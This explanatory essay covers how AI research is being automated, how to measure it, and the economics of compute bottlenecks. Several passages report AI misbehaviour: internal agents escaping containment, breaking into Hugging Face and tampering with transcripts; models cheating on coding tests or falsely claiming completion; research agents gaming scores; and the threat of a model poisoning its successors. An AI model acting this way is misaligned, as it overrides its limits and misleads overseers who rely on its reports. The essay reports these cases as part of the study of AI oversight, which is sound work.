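# Automating AI research and development: why forecasters track it, how it could speed up AI progress, and how it is measured

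## What AI research consists of and what it means to automate it

AI research automation means AI systems doing AI research and development that people used to do, whether under supervision or alone. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop hosted by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines AI research and development as scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems. This includes collecting data, inventing training methods, building tools for models to use and designing better chips, but not using AI in other sciences, such as drug discovery. Companies that build the most capable models, usually called frontier models, already use AI this way routinely, and their staff often work with a new model before the public can. The subject draws so much attention because, if a better model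 makes its builders faster, the next model may arrive sooner and help them more.

The British mathematician I. J. Good described how machines could take over the design of better machines in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which some works date a year earlier or later. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, it could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. His argument assumes a machine that is already better than people at everything, so it is of little help in understanding one that writes code well but chooses experiments badly. *RSI Is the New AGI* traces the idea from Good to Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who made it a central concern of AI alignment research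 in the 2000s and 2010s, and then to the language models and coding assistants that brought it into mainstream AI research. Small real cases had appeared by then. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), lists a 2016 project that used AI to find better training algorithms and a 2022 one that found a faster way to multiply matrices, the operation that takes up most of a neural network's computing time. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has since announced the goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and its rival Anthropic publishes the share of its own code that its model Claude writes.

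### How a frontier model gets made

Outsiders know only the outline of how large laboratories do AI research. According to the software company Arize, most of these laboratories stopped publishing their methods around the time of GPT-4, and Microsoft's 109-page report on its MAI-Thinking-1 model is a rare exception. The outline is enough to see where automation could be used, which an invented example will illustrate.

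Suppose a team suspects that its model reasons poorly because it was trained on too little mathematics. Someone has to decide whether to spend people's time and chips on this idea rather than on the dozen others on the list. Engineers then write code to change the mixture of training text and train several small models that differ only in that mixture. Some of these runs crash, and someone has to find out why. Suppose the new mixture makes the models better at mathematics but slightly worse at everything else. Many ideas are dropped at this stage, when a researcher has to judge whether the difference is real or comes from noise or a bug, and whether the effect would also appear in a very large model.

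Ideas that survive testing go into the recipe for the large training run. People collect text and clean it, because a model trained on poor text will produce poor text. Pretraining, the longest stage, runs the model on this text over and over, each time slightly adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. Later stages use training environments, which are simulated tasks with an automatic check. For example, the model may be given a broken program and tests that show whether it has repaired it. A large run can occupy thousands of chips for months, and engineers monitor it throughout because an unnoticed fault can waste days of computing time on all of them. At the end, the team tests the model, decides which changes to keep and starts on the next list of ideas.

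AI research work falls roughly into two roles that frontier companies hire for, research scientist and research engineer. According to Toner and colleagues, research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide who gets computing power. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments running, fix bugs, find efficiencies and build datasets and environments. A small interview study that they cite divides the same work into six activities (creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing results, communicating, and studying other people's work). Toner and colleagues count the first two as mainly scientists' work and the middle two as mainly engineers'. The research also depends on much work that is not itself research, such as raising money and renting hardware.

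Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) draws nearly the same line between engineering and research. It reports that people still have to set the goal of an engineering task but often don't have to supply the method anymore. Claude can also match or beat skilled people at running an experiment that someone else has specified, but it remains much weaker at choosing what to work on. How much that weakness matters depends on how much of AI progress comes from good choices and how much from patient execution, which researchers disagree about.

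### What goes in, and two ways to progress

The whole process uses four inputs: researchers' labour, experiment compute, training compute and data. Labour is the most visible. Experiment compute is the computing power that researchers use to test ideas before a full training run, and training compute is what the full run uses. The same chips can often serve either purpose, so a laboratory that launches a large run may leave its researchers waiting to run experiments. Data now includes training environments as well as text.

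AI systems can replace human labour directly, and they also produce data. One company employee at the Georgetown workshop described using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand new training environments, far more than he could have built himself. Laboratories also use language models to filter training text and grade other models' answers at a scale no human staff could match. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats data as a separate way for AI systems to improve their successors, alongside better code and designs and the division of labour among many cooperating systems. However, AI systems inside a laboratory cannot produce more chips on short notice.

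That limit is a reason to distinguish two sources of progress. A new model can be better because its makers used more training compute, or because they had better algorithms, data and training methods. Gains of the second kind are called software progress. Companies have begun to express it as a compute multiplier. They fix a level of training loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts its training text, and compare the compute the old and new methods need to reach it. If the new method needs half as much, its multiplier is 2. A laboratory that triples its chips and also finds this method can train as though it had six times its former compute, but only the factor of 2 is software progress.

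Most of the work that AI systems might take over yields software progress. The separation is not perfectly clean, because finding a better method takes experiments and experiments take compute. Still, it shows why automation could have an outsized effect. Ord sets out the relation that recent economic models use:

L = C × A

Here L is the AI labour available for research, C is the compute devoted to running it, and A is how efficiently the AI system turns compute into work. A software improvement that doubles A doubles the AI workforce, as would doubling the number of chips. Whether the larger workforce then finds the next doubling faster depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Ord also points out that because A measures efficiency, the formula only covers adding more researchers of the same quality, whereas Good was thinking about better ones.

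### Degrees of automation

"Automated" can refer to very different arrangements, as a single task can illustrate. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs.

With *assistance*, an engineer investigates the crash herself. She pastes an error message into a chatbot, reads its suggestions, copies back a few lines of code and decides what to try next. Anthropic says its staff worked roughly this way with the chatbots of 2023 to 2025.

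An engineer gave Claude little more than some text about the incident and access to the computing cluster. Claude went through the running jobs, tested one setting at a time, traced the crash to an obscure debugging flag, reproduced the fault and confirmed that a fix worked. This took about two hours, while Anthropic thinks a person would normally have needed two to three days. The work was *delegation under supervision*, since the engineer had chosen the problem and could reject the answer.

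Under *full automation*, an AI system would decide on the upgrade, notice and fix the crashes, and judge whether the upgrade was still worth having, all without an engineer and within a research programme it had set for itself. Anthropic wrote that it had not reached this point and that reaching it is not inevitable.

Delegation is harder to distinguish from full automation when the delegated task is large. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared findings with one another. That part of the project might look like full automation, but it was still delegation because humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. Anthropic reports that the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size it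 sells.

Der Spiegel (2026) reports that a critic named Yang thinks humans still decide which part of the code an AI system should improve, and must check its output because it too often invents something that does not work. Anthropic's own account supports Yang on the choice of goals. The evidence on checking is more mixed, because engineers still review Claude's code but an automated reviewer now also reads every proposed change.

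The phrase *recursive self-improvement* adds to the confusion, because people use it for nearly every point on this range. Its core meaning is AI systems building better AI systems, which then do the same. Ord applies it even where humans do almost all the work, while Anthropic uses it in the strict sense, only for a system that designs and develops its successor with full autonomy. Neither use requires a program that edits its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that the loop can run through a whole organisation of people, AI agents, automated tests and computers, as long as the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next.

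*The Last AI Built by Humans*, a preprint by Chinese researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and other institutions, proposed a finer scale in September 2026. It had not passed peer review when Live Science covered it in late October in *Could AI ever build itself?* CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* describes the five levels. At the first level, an AI system carries out improvement procedures that human engineers designed. At the second, it chooses how to upgrade itself. At the third and fourth levels, it works out what new information or experience it needs and adapts to changes after its release. At the fifth, it keeps refining the methods used to improve AI. An improvement counts only if it lasts beyond the current task and passes to successor systems, so a chatbot that corrects one of its answers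 does not qualify. The researchers gave no timetable, but they expect progress to be easier in software engineering than in robotics or scientific discovery.

The scale ranks systems by who controls each part of the loop, not by how much of the world's AI research the loop covers. A narrow system can therefore rank fairly high. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), for example, places its own system at the first three levels, and that system improves a library of skills for robots and similar agents while leaving the underlying model unchanged. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code towards goals that engineers set, so it would seem to rank lower, even though it surely matters more to the pace of AI.

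A high level also doesn't prove that anything improved much. UA.News' *Chinese researchers propose five levels of AI self-improvement* mentions A-Evolve-Training, a system that tested training approaches over four cycles and slightly raised the benchmark scores of a language model with 30 billion parameters. Peter Bentley of University College London was unimpressed because programs that improve through feedback have existed for decades. The preprint also warns that an AI system may raise its scores by exploiting weaknesses in the tests. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) addresses this problem with a different scale, which grades evidence and records human involvement separately. The lowest grade covers adaptation within one task, and the highest requires a controlled comparison in which the revised system learns better afterwards than the unrevised one did.

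### Ability, use and effect

Even a perfect grading of autonomy would not show whether AI is improving faster. Much public argument fails to distinguish between what AI systems can do in tests, how much researchers use them, and whether progress speeds up as a result.

*Ability* is the easiest to measure from outside. A tester sets a task, such as repairing a program or reproducing the result of a published paper, and scores the outcome. Toner and colleagues regard such tests as leading indicators, because a system must be able to do a task before anyone can adopt it for that task. They rank the tasks from engineering at the bottom, through running experiments and then proposing them, to setting the direction of a whole research programme at the top. However, test tasks come with clear instructions and a known standard of success, which researchers often lack in real work.

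*Use* can be measured through budgets, code repositories and records of delegated tasks. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced a chart from OpenAI of the median researcher's daily spending on AI, which was near zero in February 2026, around $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. Figures like these come from real work, but they lag behind what AI can do, and companies choose when to release them. They also don't measure how useful the work was. Spending data are consistent with both of the interpretations that Toner and colleagues found among observers. Some see heavy use as the start of Good's feedback loop, while others see it as something like the move from machine code to modern programming languages.

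*Effect* needs two measures. Uplift is how much more a researcher gets done with AI help than without it. Acceleration is the present rate of AI capability progress divided by an earlier rate, so an acceleration of 2x means that one year now brings as much progress as two years did at the earlier rate. Anthropic advises against inferring either measure from the use figures. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company calls that "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain. Acceleration can also be small when uplift is large, for instance if researchers finish their code sooner but then have to wait for the same chips.

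Faster progress also doesn't prove that AI is automating research. A laboratory may speed up mainly because it hired more people or bought more compute, and the measured rise in pace would look the same as one caused by AI. To credit a faster pace to automation, evaluators therefore need tests of what AI can do, records of how it is used, and some comparison of work done with and without it.

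## The argument for watching this capability before others

Testing whether AI can do AI research uses time and money that evaluators could spend on more obvious dangers, such as models that help people break into computer networks or make biological weapons. The case for watching research ability first rests on five premises:

1. Faster AI research brings forward every other AI capability, including dangerous ones in cybersecurity and biology.
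2. It shortens the time between noticing a danger and having a defence against it.
3. It happens inside companies, on models they have not released, so outsiders may learn of it late.
4. AI systems that do the research shape their successors, so errors or bad aims could carry over.
5. A lead that compounds could concentrate power in one company or state.

### Who makes the case

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) argues for all five in some form. Its 22 authors include OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Some work for companies trying to automate research, so they know things outsiders don't, but they also have an interest in making the technology sound powerful.

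The paper reviews existing evidence and reports no new experiment. Its authors define an intelligence explosion as AI-driven progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. They think software improvements alone might cause one, and they list what could prevent it: ideas becoming harder to find, shortages of compute or data, tasks that AI cannot do, and slow steps such as long training runs. They call the evidence on compute mixed and say they have no direct evidence on the slow steps. They therefore base their call for action more on the stakes than on a claim that an explosion is likely. They want governments to learn what is happening inside the companies, develop ways to steer or slow the process, and prepare for its effects.

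A small interview study gives some idea of how widely AI researchers share the worry. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 people and interviewed the 25 who agreed, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had done so before, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and followed 14 core questions, including how AI would speed up AI research, whether companies would release systems that could do this, and how the risks compared with other AI risks.

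According to Field and colleagues, 20 of the 25 participants placed the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. Sixteen raised technical doubts about explosive growth, so at least 11 must have held both views. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could improve themselves recursively. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automation, whereas academics more often saw major obstacles.

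These counts are more useful for understanding researchers' reasons than for estimating how common each opinion is. Fewer than one in seven of those invited took part. Ten participants came through personal contacts or recommendations, and another seven had published on subjects such as AI-assisted research or intelligence explosions, so the sample leans towards people already interested in the subject. One author identified the themes alone, and Claude sorted participants' positions for the charts.

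### Faster arrival and less time to prepare

The first premise depends on frontier companies building general-purpose models. A more efficient way to train such a model can improve its programming, chemistry and ability to find security flaws at the same time. In 18 of the 25 interviews, participants described automated research as amplifying other AI risks, and one called it a "superset worry".

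But "every other capability" is an overstatement. Participants in Toner and colleagues' workshop disagreed about whether a system that excels at AI research would do well in other fields. The disagreement was partly about sample efficiency, which is how little data a system needs to learn a new task, and partly about trial and error. In many fields, even the best experts have to run one experiment before they can design the next. Software attacks suit fast learning because an AI system can see at once whether an attempt worked. Biology gives slower, noisier and more expensive feedback, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. The premise is therefore stronger for cyber capabilities than for biological discovery. This is only somewhat reassuring about biological weapons, since reproducing a known pathogen doesn't require new biology.

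The second premise depends on whether faster AI speeds up defences as much as dangers. Chan and colleagues compare viruses with vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and distribute a vaccine and inject each recipient.

Faster AI progress can leave too little time to prepare for a dangerous capability, even if AI also speeds up work on the defence. As a hypothetical example, suppose experts foresee the capability 24 months ahead, and the defence takes six months to design and 12 to manufacture. The defence would be ready six months early. If AI progress were twice as fast, the capability would arrive after 12 months. If AI also halved the design time to three months but manufacturing still took 12, the defence would take 15 months and arrive three months late.

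In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders may keep pace with each other better because so much of their work is digital, though Chan and colleagues note that human procedures can still slow defenders. The premise is strongest for dangers whose remedies depend on factories, legislation or large numbers of people changing what they do. Field and colleagues found 17 transcripts that expressed the related fear that AI development would outpace people's ability to understand or control it.

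### Research behind closed doors

A model that does AI research can repay its costs while being used only inside the company, whereas a company normally has to sell access to a model that finds security flaws to earn money from it. Secrecy alone does not set AI research apart, because new cyber and biological abilities also appear first in unreleased models. One of Field and colleagues' participants suggested that $100,000 of computing power might do research worth $1 million in salaries, in which case renting the same chips to customers could be less profitable.

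Participants disagreed about whether companies would release such a model. In 12 transcripts they pointed out that a release would help competitors, and in ten that serving customers would use up scarce compute. In ten they expected financial pressure to force a release, since these companies need revenue to show their investors. According to the paper's abstract, 17 of 25 participants expected companies increasingly to reserve such systems for internal or government use. The count in the results section is less lopsided and safer to rely on. Of the 20 people who answered clearly, half expected internal use, a fifth expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or on government.

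Toner and colleagues think the result could be a "major strategic surprise", in which research speeds up greatly inside a company but has few visible effects until the company's systems begin to operate outside it. Outsiders can see the usage figures that Anthropic and OpenAI choose to publish, but Chan and colleagues report that mandatory reporting rules either cover internal use inadequately or don't specify which indicators companies must disclose. Someone who tests only released products could therefore miss the period when automated research first had large effects.

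### What successors could inherit

If an AI system that grades other models' answers tends to reward confident but wrong ones, the next model trained on its grades will learn to give such answers, even if neither system has a harmful aim. Chan and colleagues warn that a system with a harmful aim might deliberately "poison" the development of its successors.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk of deliberate harm by the company's models. It rated the risk that their misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". The assessment covered models in use in summer 2025, which were much less capable than those of 2026.

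A later incident showed that agents can evade the limits their developers set. Chan and colleagues describe how OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 internal agents a set of cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised internet access, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. This was a failure of containment during testing, not one model corrupting the training of another.

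Ordinary errors are easier to document. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time. It also reports that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed its task in 29% of samples. Impossible tasks elicit a model's worst behavior, so these rates are weak evidence of how often it cheats in normal work.

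Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that reviewers will find mistakes made by AI systems doing research harder to catch than human ones. Training rewards work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones people overlook. Copies of one model also share its blind spots, so agreement among a hundred of them may be little stronger evidence than the opinion of one.

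A serious fault might not survive from one generation of models to the next, because developers test each new model and would probably notice a crude fault. The possibility that one survives becomes more worrying as AI systems take over the testing too.

### Who would hold the lead

Chan and colleagues observe that checks on power between states or between companies work only while no party can vastly outthink the others. A state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and rivals who expected this might attack first. They also estimate that, once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, a single frontier developer's computers could do the work of at least several million such researchers, whereas the companies now employ thousands.

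A lead matters less if others soon catch up. The paper cites a May 2026 estimate that openly available models trail the best closed ones by four months. If the leaders moved ten times as fast and the others still trailed by four months, the gap would equal 40 months of progress at today's pace. The size of the lead therefore depends on whether research accelerates that much and whether the leader can keep its methods secret.

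*Measuring AI R&D Automation* describes a more modest way for power to become concentrated, one that doesn't require a large lead over competitors. A company that needs fewer human researchers also has fewer employees who might object to a decision, so a small group could make large advances with little scrutiny from colleagues.

The interviews support this premise less than the paper's abstract implies. The abstract lists power concentration among the concerns participants raised most often, but the authors found it in only six of the 25 transcripts. Fear that human researchers would lose their relevance or their jobs was just as common.

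### Broad automation and slow adoption

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett rejected the focus on research in their 2025 post *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, published the post in *Gradient Updates*, a newsletter in which authors express their own views. American labour productivity rose by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022, and Erdil and Barnett attribute only about 0.4 percentage points of that to public and private research. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. They conclude that AI would create the most economic value by automating ordinary work.

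They also doubted that AI would automate research before other jobs. They listed 14 tasks that medical scientists perform and judged that abstract reasoning alone would suffice for six, only one of which was among the five most important. An AI system that could do the whole job would need to operate software, coordinate with people and manage long projects, and by then it could do most other jobs too. They concluded that ordinary workplace abilities would probably be more important to track than research abilities.

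Erdil and Barnett's growth figures may well be right, but a capability can produce a small share of economic value and still determine how soon other capabilities arrive. They also expect broad automation to be highly visible because it would displace many workers. If so, employment statistics and public complaints would reveal it without much special monitoring, whereas automated research could advance a long way inside a few companies before anyone else noticed.

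The example of medical scientists does not carry over well either. They handle tissue samples and toxic materials, while AI researchers work mainly on computers and often have clear measures of success. AI companies also have unmatched data on how their own staff work. By August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude led about a quarter of its AI research and development under human supervision. This is the company's own figure, and it falls well short of full automation, but Erdil and Barnett expected only full automation to come late. Their argument about compute is more damaging. If researchers need more chips to run more experiments, extra AI labour will soon stop helping, and other capabilities won't arrive much earlier than they otherwise would.

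In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue instead that the diffusion of AI methods into everyday use, rather than their invention, sets the pace of AI's effects on society. People have to change their habits, and organisations their procedures, before a new method makes much difference. Toner and colleagues give a technical reason to expect a similar delay. AI companies have plenty of data about AI research but much less about the details of other industries, so a system that automates their own work may need costly adaptation before it is useful in a hospital or a factory.

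Slow diffusion gives less protection against people who don't need anyone's cooperation. A hospital may take years to approve and install a new security system, while a criminal can use a new attack on the day he gets it. Slow diffusion then delays the defence more than the attack, which strengthens the second premise. Where adoption is slow on both sides, Toner and colleagues note that the delay could give governments time to respond. Governments can use that time only if they know it has begun.

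### Misuse as the nearer danger

Another objection is that a model hurts nobody by improving training code, whereas a cyberattack can shut down a hospital and an engineered pathogen can kill people. On this view, evaluators should first test for the abilities that attackers would use. Anthropic's safeguards long reflected a similar order. Bowman and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for matching safeguards to dangers, had so far come into force primarily because of high-stakes human misuse.

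Misuse tests show what a model can do now, and measures of how well AI can do AI research help show how soon the next model will be able to do more. A team that needs two years to stockpile vaccines needs both, because finding today's model safe is little help if a dangerous one arrives in nine months.

This reply justifies tracking the automation of AI research early because it could provide the first warning. It doesn't settle which danger deserves the most spending, so it doesn't justify taking money from work on misuse. If an existing model can already help an attacker, its developer needs better safeguards immediately, and a forecast of the next model adds little.

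### Can automated safety research keep up?

If AI speeds up safety research as much as it speeds up everything else, faster progress need not make the world more dangerous. Some of the best evidence for this hope comes from an Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), which tested whether AI agents could correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models. These included deception, sycophancy (going along with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards).

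For each fault, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small, openly available model. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote the code, which a monitor checked before the agent could run it. The small model was then trained with each method for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and a separate program scored the result. The agents could read one another's findings, but they were not allowed to copy a stronger model's behaviour or train on test questions.

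The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that rises from 0.6 to 0.9 on a test with a maximum of 1 has closed 75% of the gap to a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this percentage across three to five tests, so a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve the model on even one of them. Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

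According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For each of the ten faults, their top method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further checks kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times larger.

In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat stronger model. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. This went further than the April experiment on weak supervisors, described in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). In that experiment, agents recovered 97% of the gap between two small models, while two human researchers recovered 23%. The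 agents' work produced no statistically significant gain on Claude Sonnet 4.

The August comparison between agents and people has limits. Chen and colleagues asked 28 safety researchers for ideas and gave each up to eight hours. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human idea on each of the seven faults the researchers had addressed. But the researchers could not see a result and try again, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so was partly due to luck. For deception, Anthropic reports in its summary that Claude closed 85% of the gap and humans closed 20%, but the human figure is an average over six researchers. Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

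A monitor found that the agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%), though none of these produced a method that the study reported as its best. In 26 of the 39, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, it imitated the format of a test or disguised a forbidden plan. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which also made the final decision on each suspected case. If Bowkis and colleagues are right about shared blind spots, the true rate could be higher.

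The main limit is that the paper's claim covers only "well-characterized" failures. That qualifier is in the paper's title but not in the title used on Anthropic's blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. An agent can improve a score only if someone has devised one, and some faults may appear only when a model works by itself for days, which takes much longer to test than half an hour. Chen and colleagues therefore warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability. They also did not check whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

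Bowkis and colleagues explain why this difference may persist. Developers can make a model more capable by training it, measuring the results and adjusting, but they cannot release a dangerous model to find out whether it causes a disaster, so safety work has to rely on indirect evidence. That evidence can mislead even when every study is sound, because fifty experiments that share one mistaken assumption may look like overwhelming proof of safety.

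Their claim rests on argument rather than experiment, but it fits the limits that Chen and colleagues describe. Automated safety research may well keep up with faults that people already know how to measure, but there is much less reason to expect this when the hard part is deciding what to measure.

### If no intelligence explosion occurs

Even if AI makes research somewhat faster and the speedup then levels off, perhaps for lack of chips, outsiders could still find out late what companies were doing with unreleased models, and those models could still pass faults to their successors. Both problems could occur even if progress didn't speed up at all.

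The premises about earlier capabilities and shorter preparation time require faster progress, but not progress that keeps accelerating. In the vaccine example, progress at a steady twice the usual speed was enough to make the defence three months late. If progress doesn't keep accelerating, only the premise about a compounding lead fails, and even then a few people might run a very large research effort with hardly any colleagues in a position to object.

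## How automated tasks turn into faster research

Suppose each change to a laboratory's training program takes its engineers five hours: four to write and test the code and one to review it. An AI system that writes and tests code ten times faster cuts the four hours to 24 minutes. The review still takes an hour, so each change takes 84 minutes instead of 300, and the engineers can make about 3.6 times as many changes. Even if the AI system wrote and tested the code instantly, the hour of review would limit them to five times as many.

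Computer engineers know this relation as Amdahl's law:

S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that AI speeds up, s is how many times faster that part becomes, and S is the speedup of the whole. In the example, p is 0.8 and s is 10, so S = 1/(0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6. As s grows without limit, p/s approaches 0 and S approaches 1/0.2, or 5.

Once an AI system is fast, having it take on more of the work speeds up research more than making it even faster. If it could also do half of the reviewing at ten times the speed, p, the share of the work it speeds up, would rise to 0.9. All the work together would then go 5.3 times faster, which is more than infinitely fast coding alone could achieve. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this distinction in an economic model of AI research, where better technology gets more research out of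 the same chips and also reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do.

Applying Amdahl's law here assumes that engineers who save time writing code can spend it reviewing code. If only a few senior people can do the reviews and they are already busy, faster writing will barely increase the number of changes that are approved.

### A faster kernel and a slower queue

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) announced an AI system that writes programs, tests them automatically and builds on the best ones. The system found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication in Gemini, Google's family of language models. This sped up the kernel, the small program that runs the multiplication on the chips, by 23% and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

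These two figures let us calculate p, the kernel's share of the original training time. At 1.23 times its old speed, the kernel takes 1/1.23 of its old time, a saving of 18.7%. If that cut total training time by 1%, then p × 0.187 = 0.01, and p is about 5.3%. VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* quotes the DeepMind researcher Alexander Novikov as saying that the team improved the kernel's running time by 23%. If he meant that the running time fell by 23%, p is 0.01/0.23, or about 4.3%. Even a kernel that took no time at all would therefore have shortened training by only about 4% to 5%.

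AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1%, but the saving in human labour was much larger. According to Google DeepMind, optimising a kernel used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments. AlphaEvolve's gain is therefore several-fold if it is measured by engineers' time saved rather than by training time.

Kernels also have limited room for improvement. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that a kernel already running at half of its possible efficiency can become at most twice as efficient. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making existing code run faster, and less in designing new model architectures. Progress might then come in a "growth spurt" that fades as the parts AI cannot improve make up most of the cost.

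Anthropic has met a similar limit internally. As its staff merged more code written by Claude, human review became what the company calls "a new bottleneck". Anthropic estimates from past records that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its claude.ai website, leaving the rest for people to find. It also reports that its employees now produce far more ideas and prototypes than the company can pursue.

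Software developers elsewhere seem to face the same problem. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. The two figures are not strictly comparable because 180% is the top of a range. The gap could arise because testing, review and decisions about what to release did not speed up as much as coding, or because much of the extra code was of little value.

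Some steps in AI research take just as long with more workers. Training a large model can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. If each new model took three months of research and then three months of training, instantaneous research would only halve the time between models. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research organisation Forethought, names long training runs as one of two major obstacles to very fast software progress. Developers can avoid some of the wait by training an existing model further instead of starting again, or by using more efficient methods to shorten a run rather than to build a better model. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far these approaches can go.

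### When researchers wait for chips

The other major obstacle Forethought identifies is a fixed supply of computing power. An AI system that writes experiments ten times faster doesn't make them run faster. If a laboratory's chips are already busy, the new experiments have to wait.

Economists often describe this kind of situation with a formula called the Cobb–Douglas function:

output = labour^a × compute^(1−a)

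Here output is the rate at which a laboratory finds software improvements, labour is the combined research work of people and AI systems, and compute means experiment compute. The exponent a, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly output responds to labour. Suppose AI multiplies effective labour by 12 while compute stays the same. If a is 0.3, output rises by a factor of 12^0.3, or about 2.1. Each further tenfold increase in labour roughly doubles output again, so output keeps rising but with diminishing returns.

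The value 0.3 is illustrative but not arbitrary. If a company divides its budget to get the most research for its money, the share it spends on labour equals a. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models. That estimate predates the coding agents of 2025 and 2026, and no laboratory publishes how it now divides its research budget between people, experiments and running AI systems.

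AI workers also need chips. If a laboratory used a quarter of its experiment compute to run them, the gain in the example would fall from 2.1 to about 1.7, because the loss of experiment compute would multiply output by 0.75^0.7. Laboratories evidently think this use of compute is worthwhile. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

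The Cobb–Douglas formula assumes that enough labour can always make up for scarce compute. A more general formula, the constant elasticity of substitution or CES function, drops this assumption. With equal weights on the two inputs it is:

output = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. When they are complements, a shortage of either one limits output. Cobb–Douglas is the case where σ is exactly 1.

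If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula simplifies to 2/(1/compute + 1/labour). With compute fixed at 1, as labour grows without limit, 1/labour approaches zero and output approaches 2. Adding any number of brilliant researchers would therefore at most double a laboratory's previous rate of progress.

| Effective labour, with compute fixed | Output, Cobb–Douglas with a = 0.3 | Output, CES with σ = 0.5 |
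|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 12 times | 2.1 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 times | 4.0 times | 2.0 times |
| 1 million times | 63 times | 2.0 times |

The two formulas give similar results with 12 times as much labour but very different results with a million times as much. If a laboratory's output doubled after it adopted AI agents, the laboratory could not tell from this alone whether output was near a ceiling or could still grow much further.

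The ceiling is also very sensitive to the elasticity. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) quotes an Epoch AI argument that uses an estimate of about 0.7 for the elasticity between labour and capital in American manufacturing. With equal weights, this would cap software progress at roughly six times its present speed. An elasticity of 0.83 would raise the cap to 32 times, and one of 0.91 to 1,024 times. Predicting whether chips will soon limit automated research therefore requires a fairly precise estimate of the elasticity for AI research itself.

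### What AI companies' spending shows

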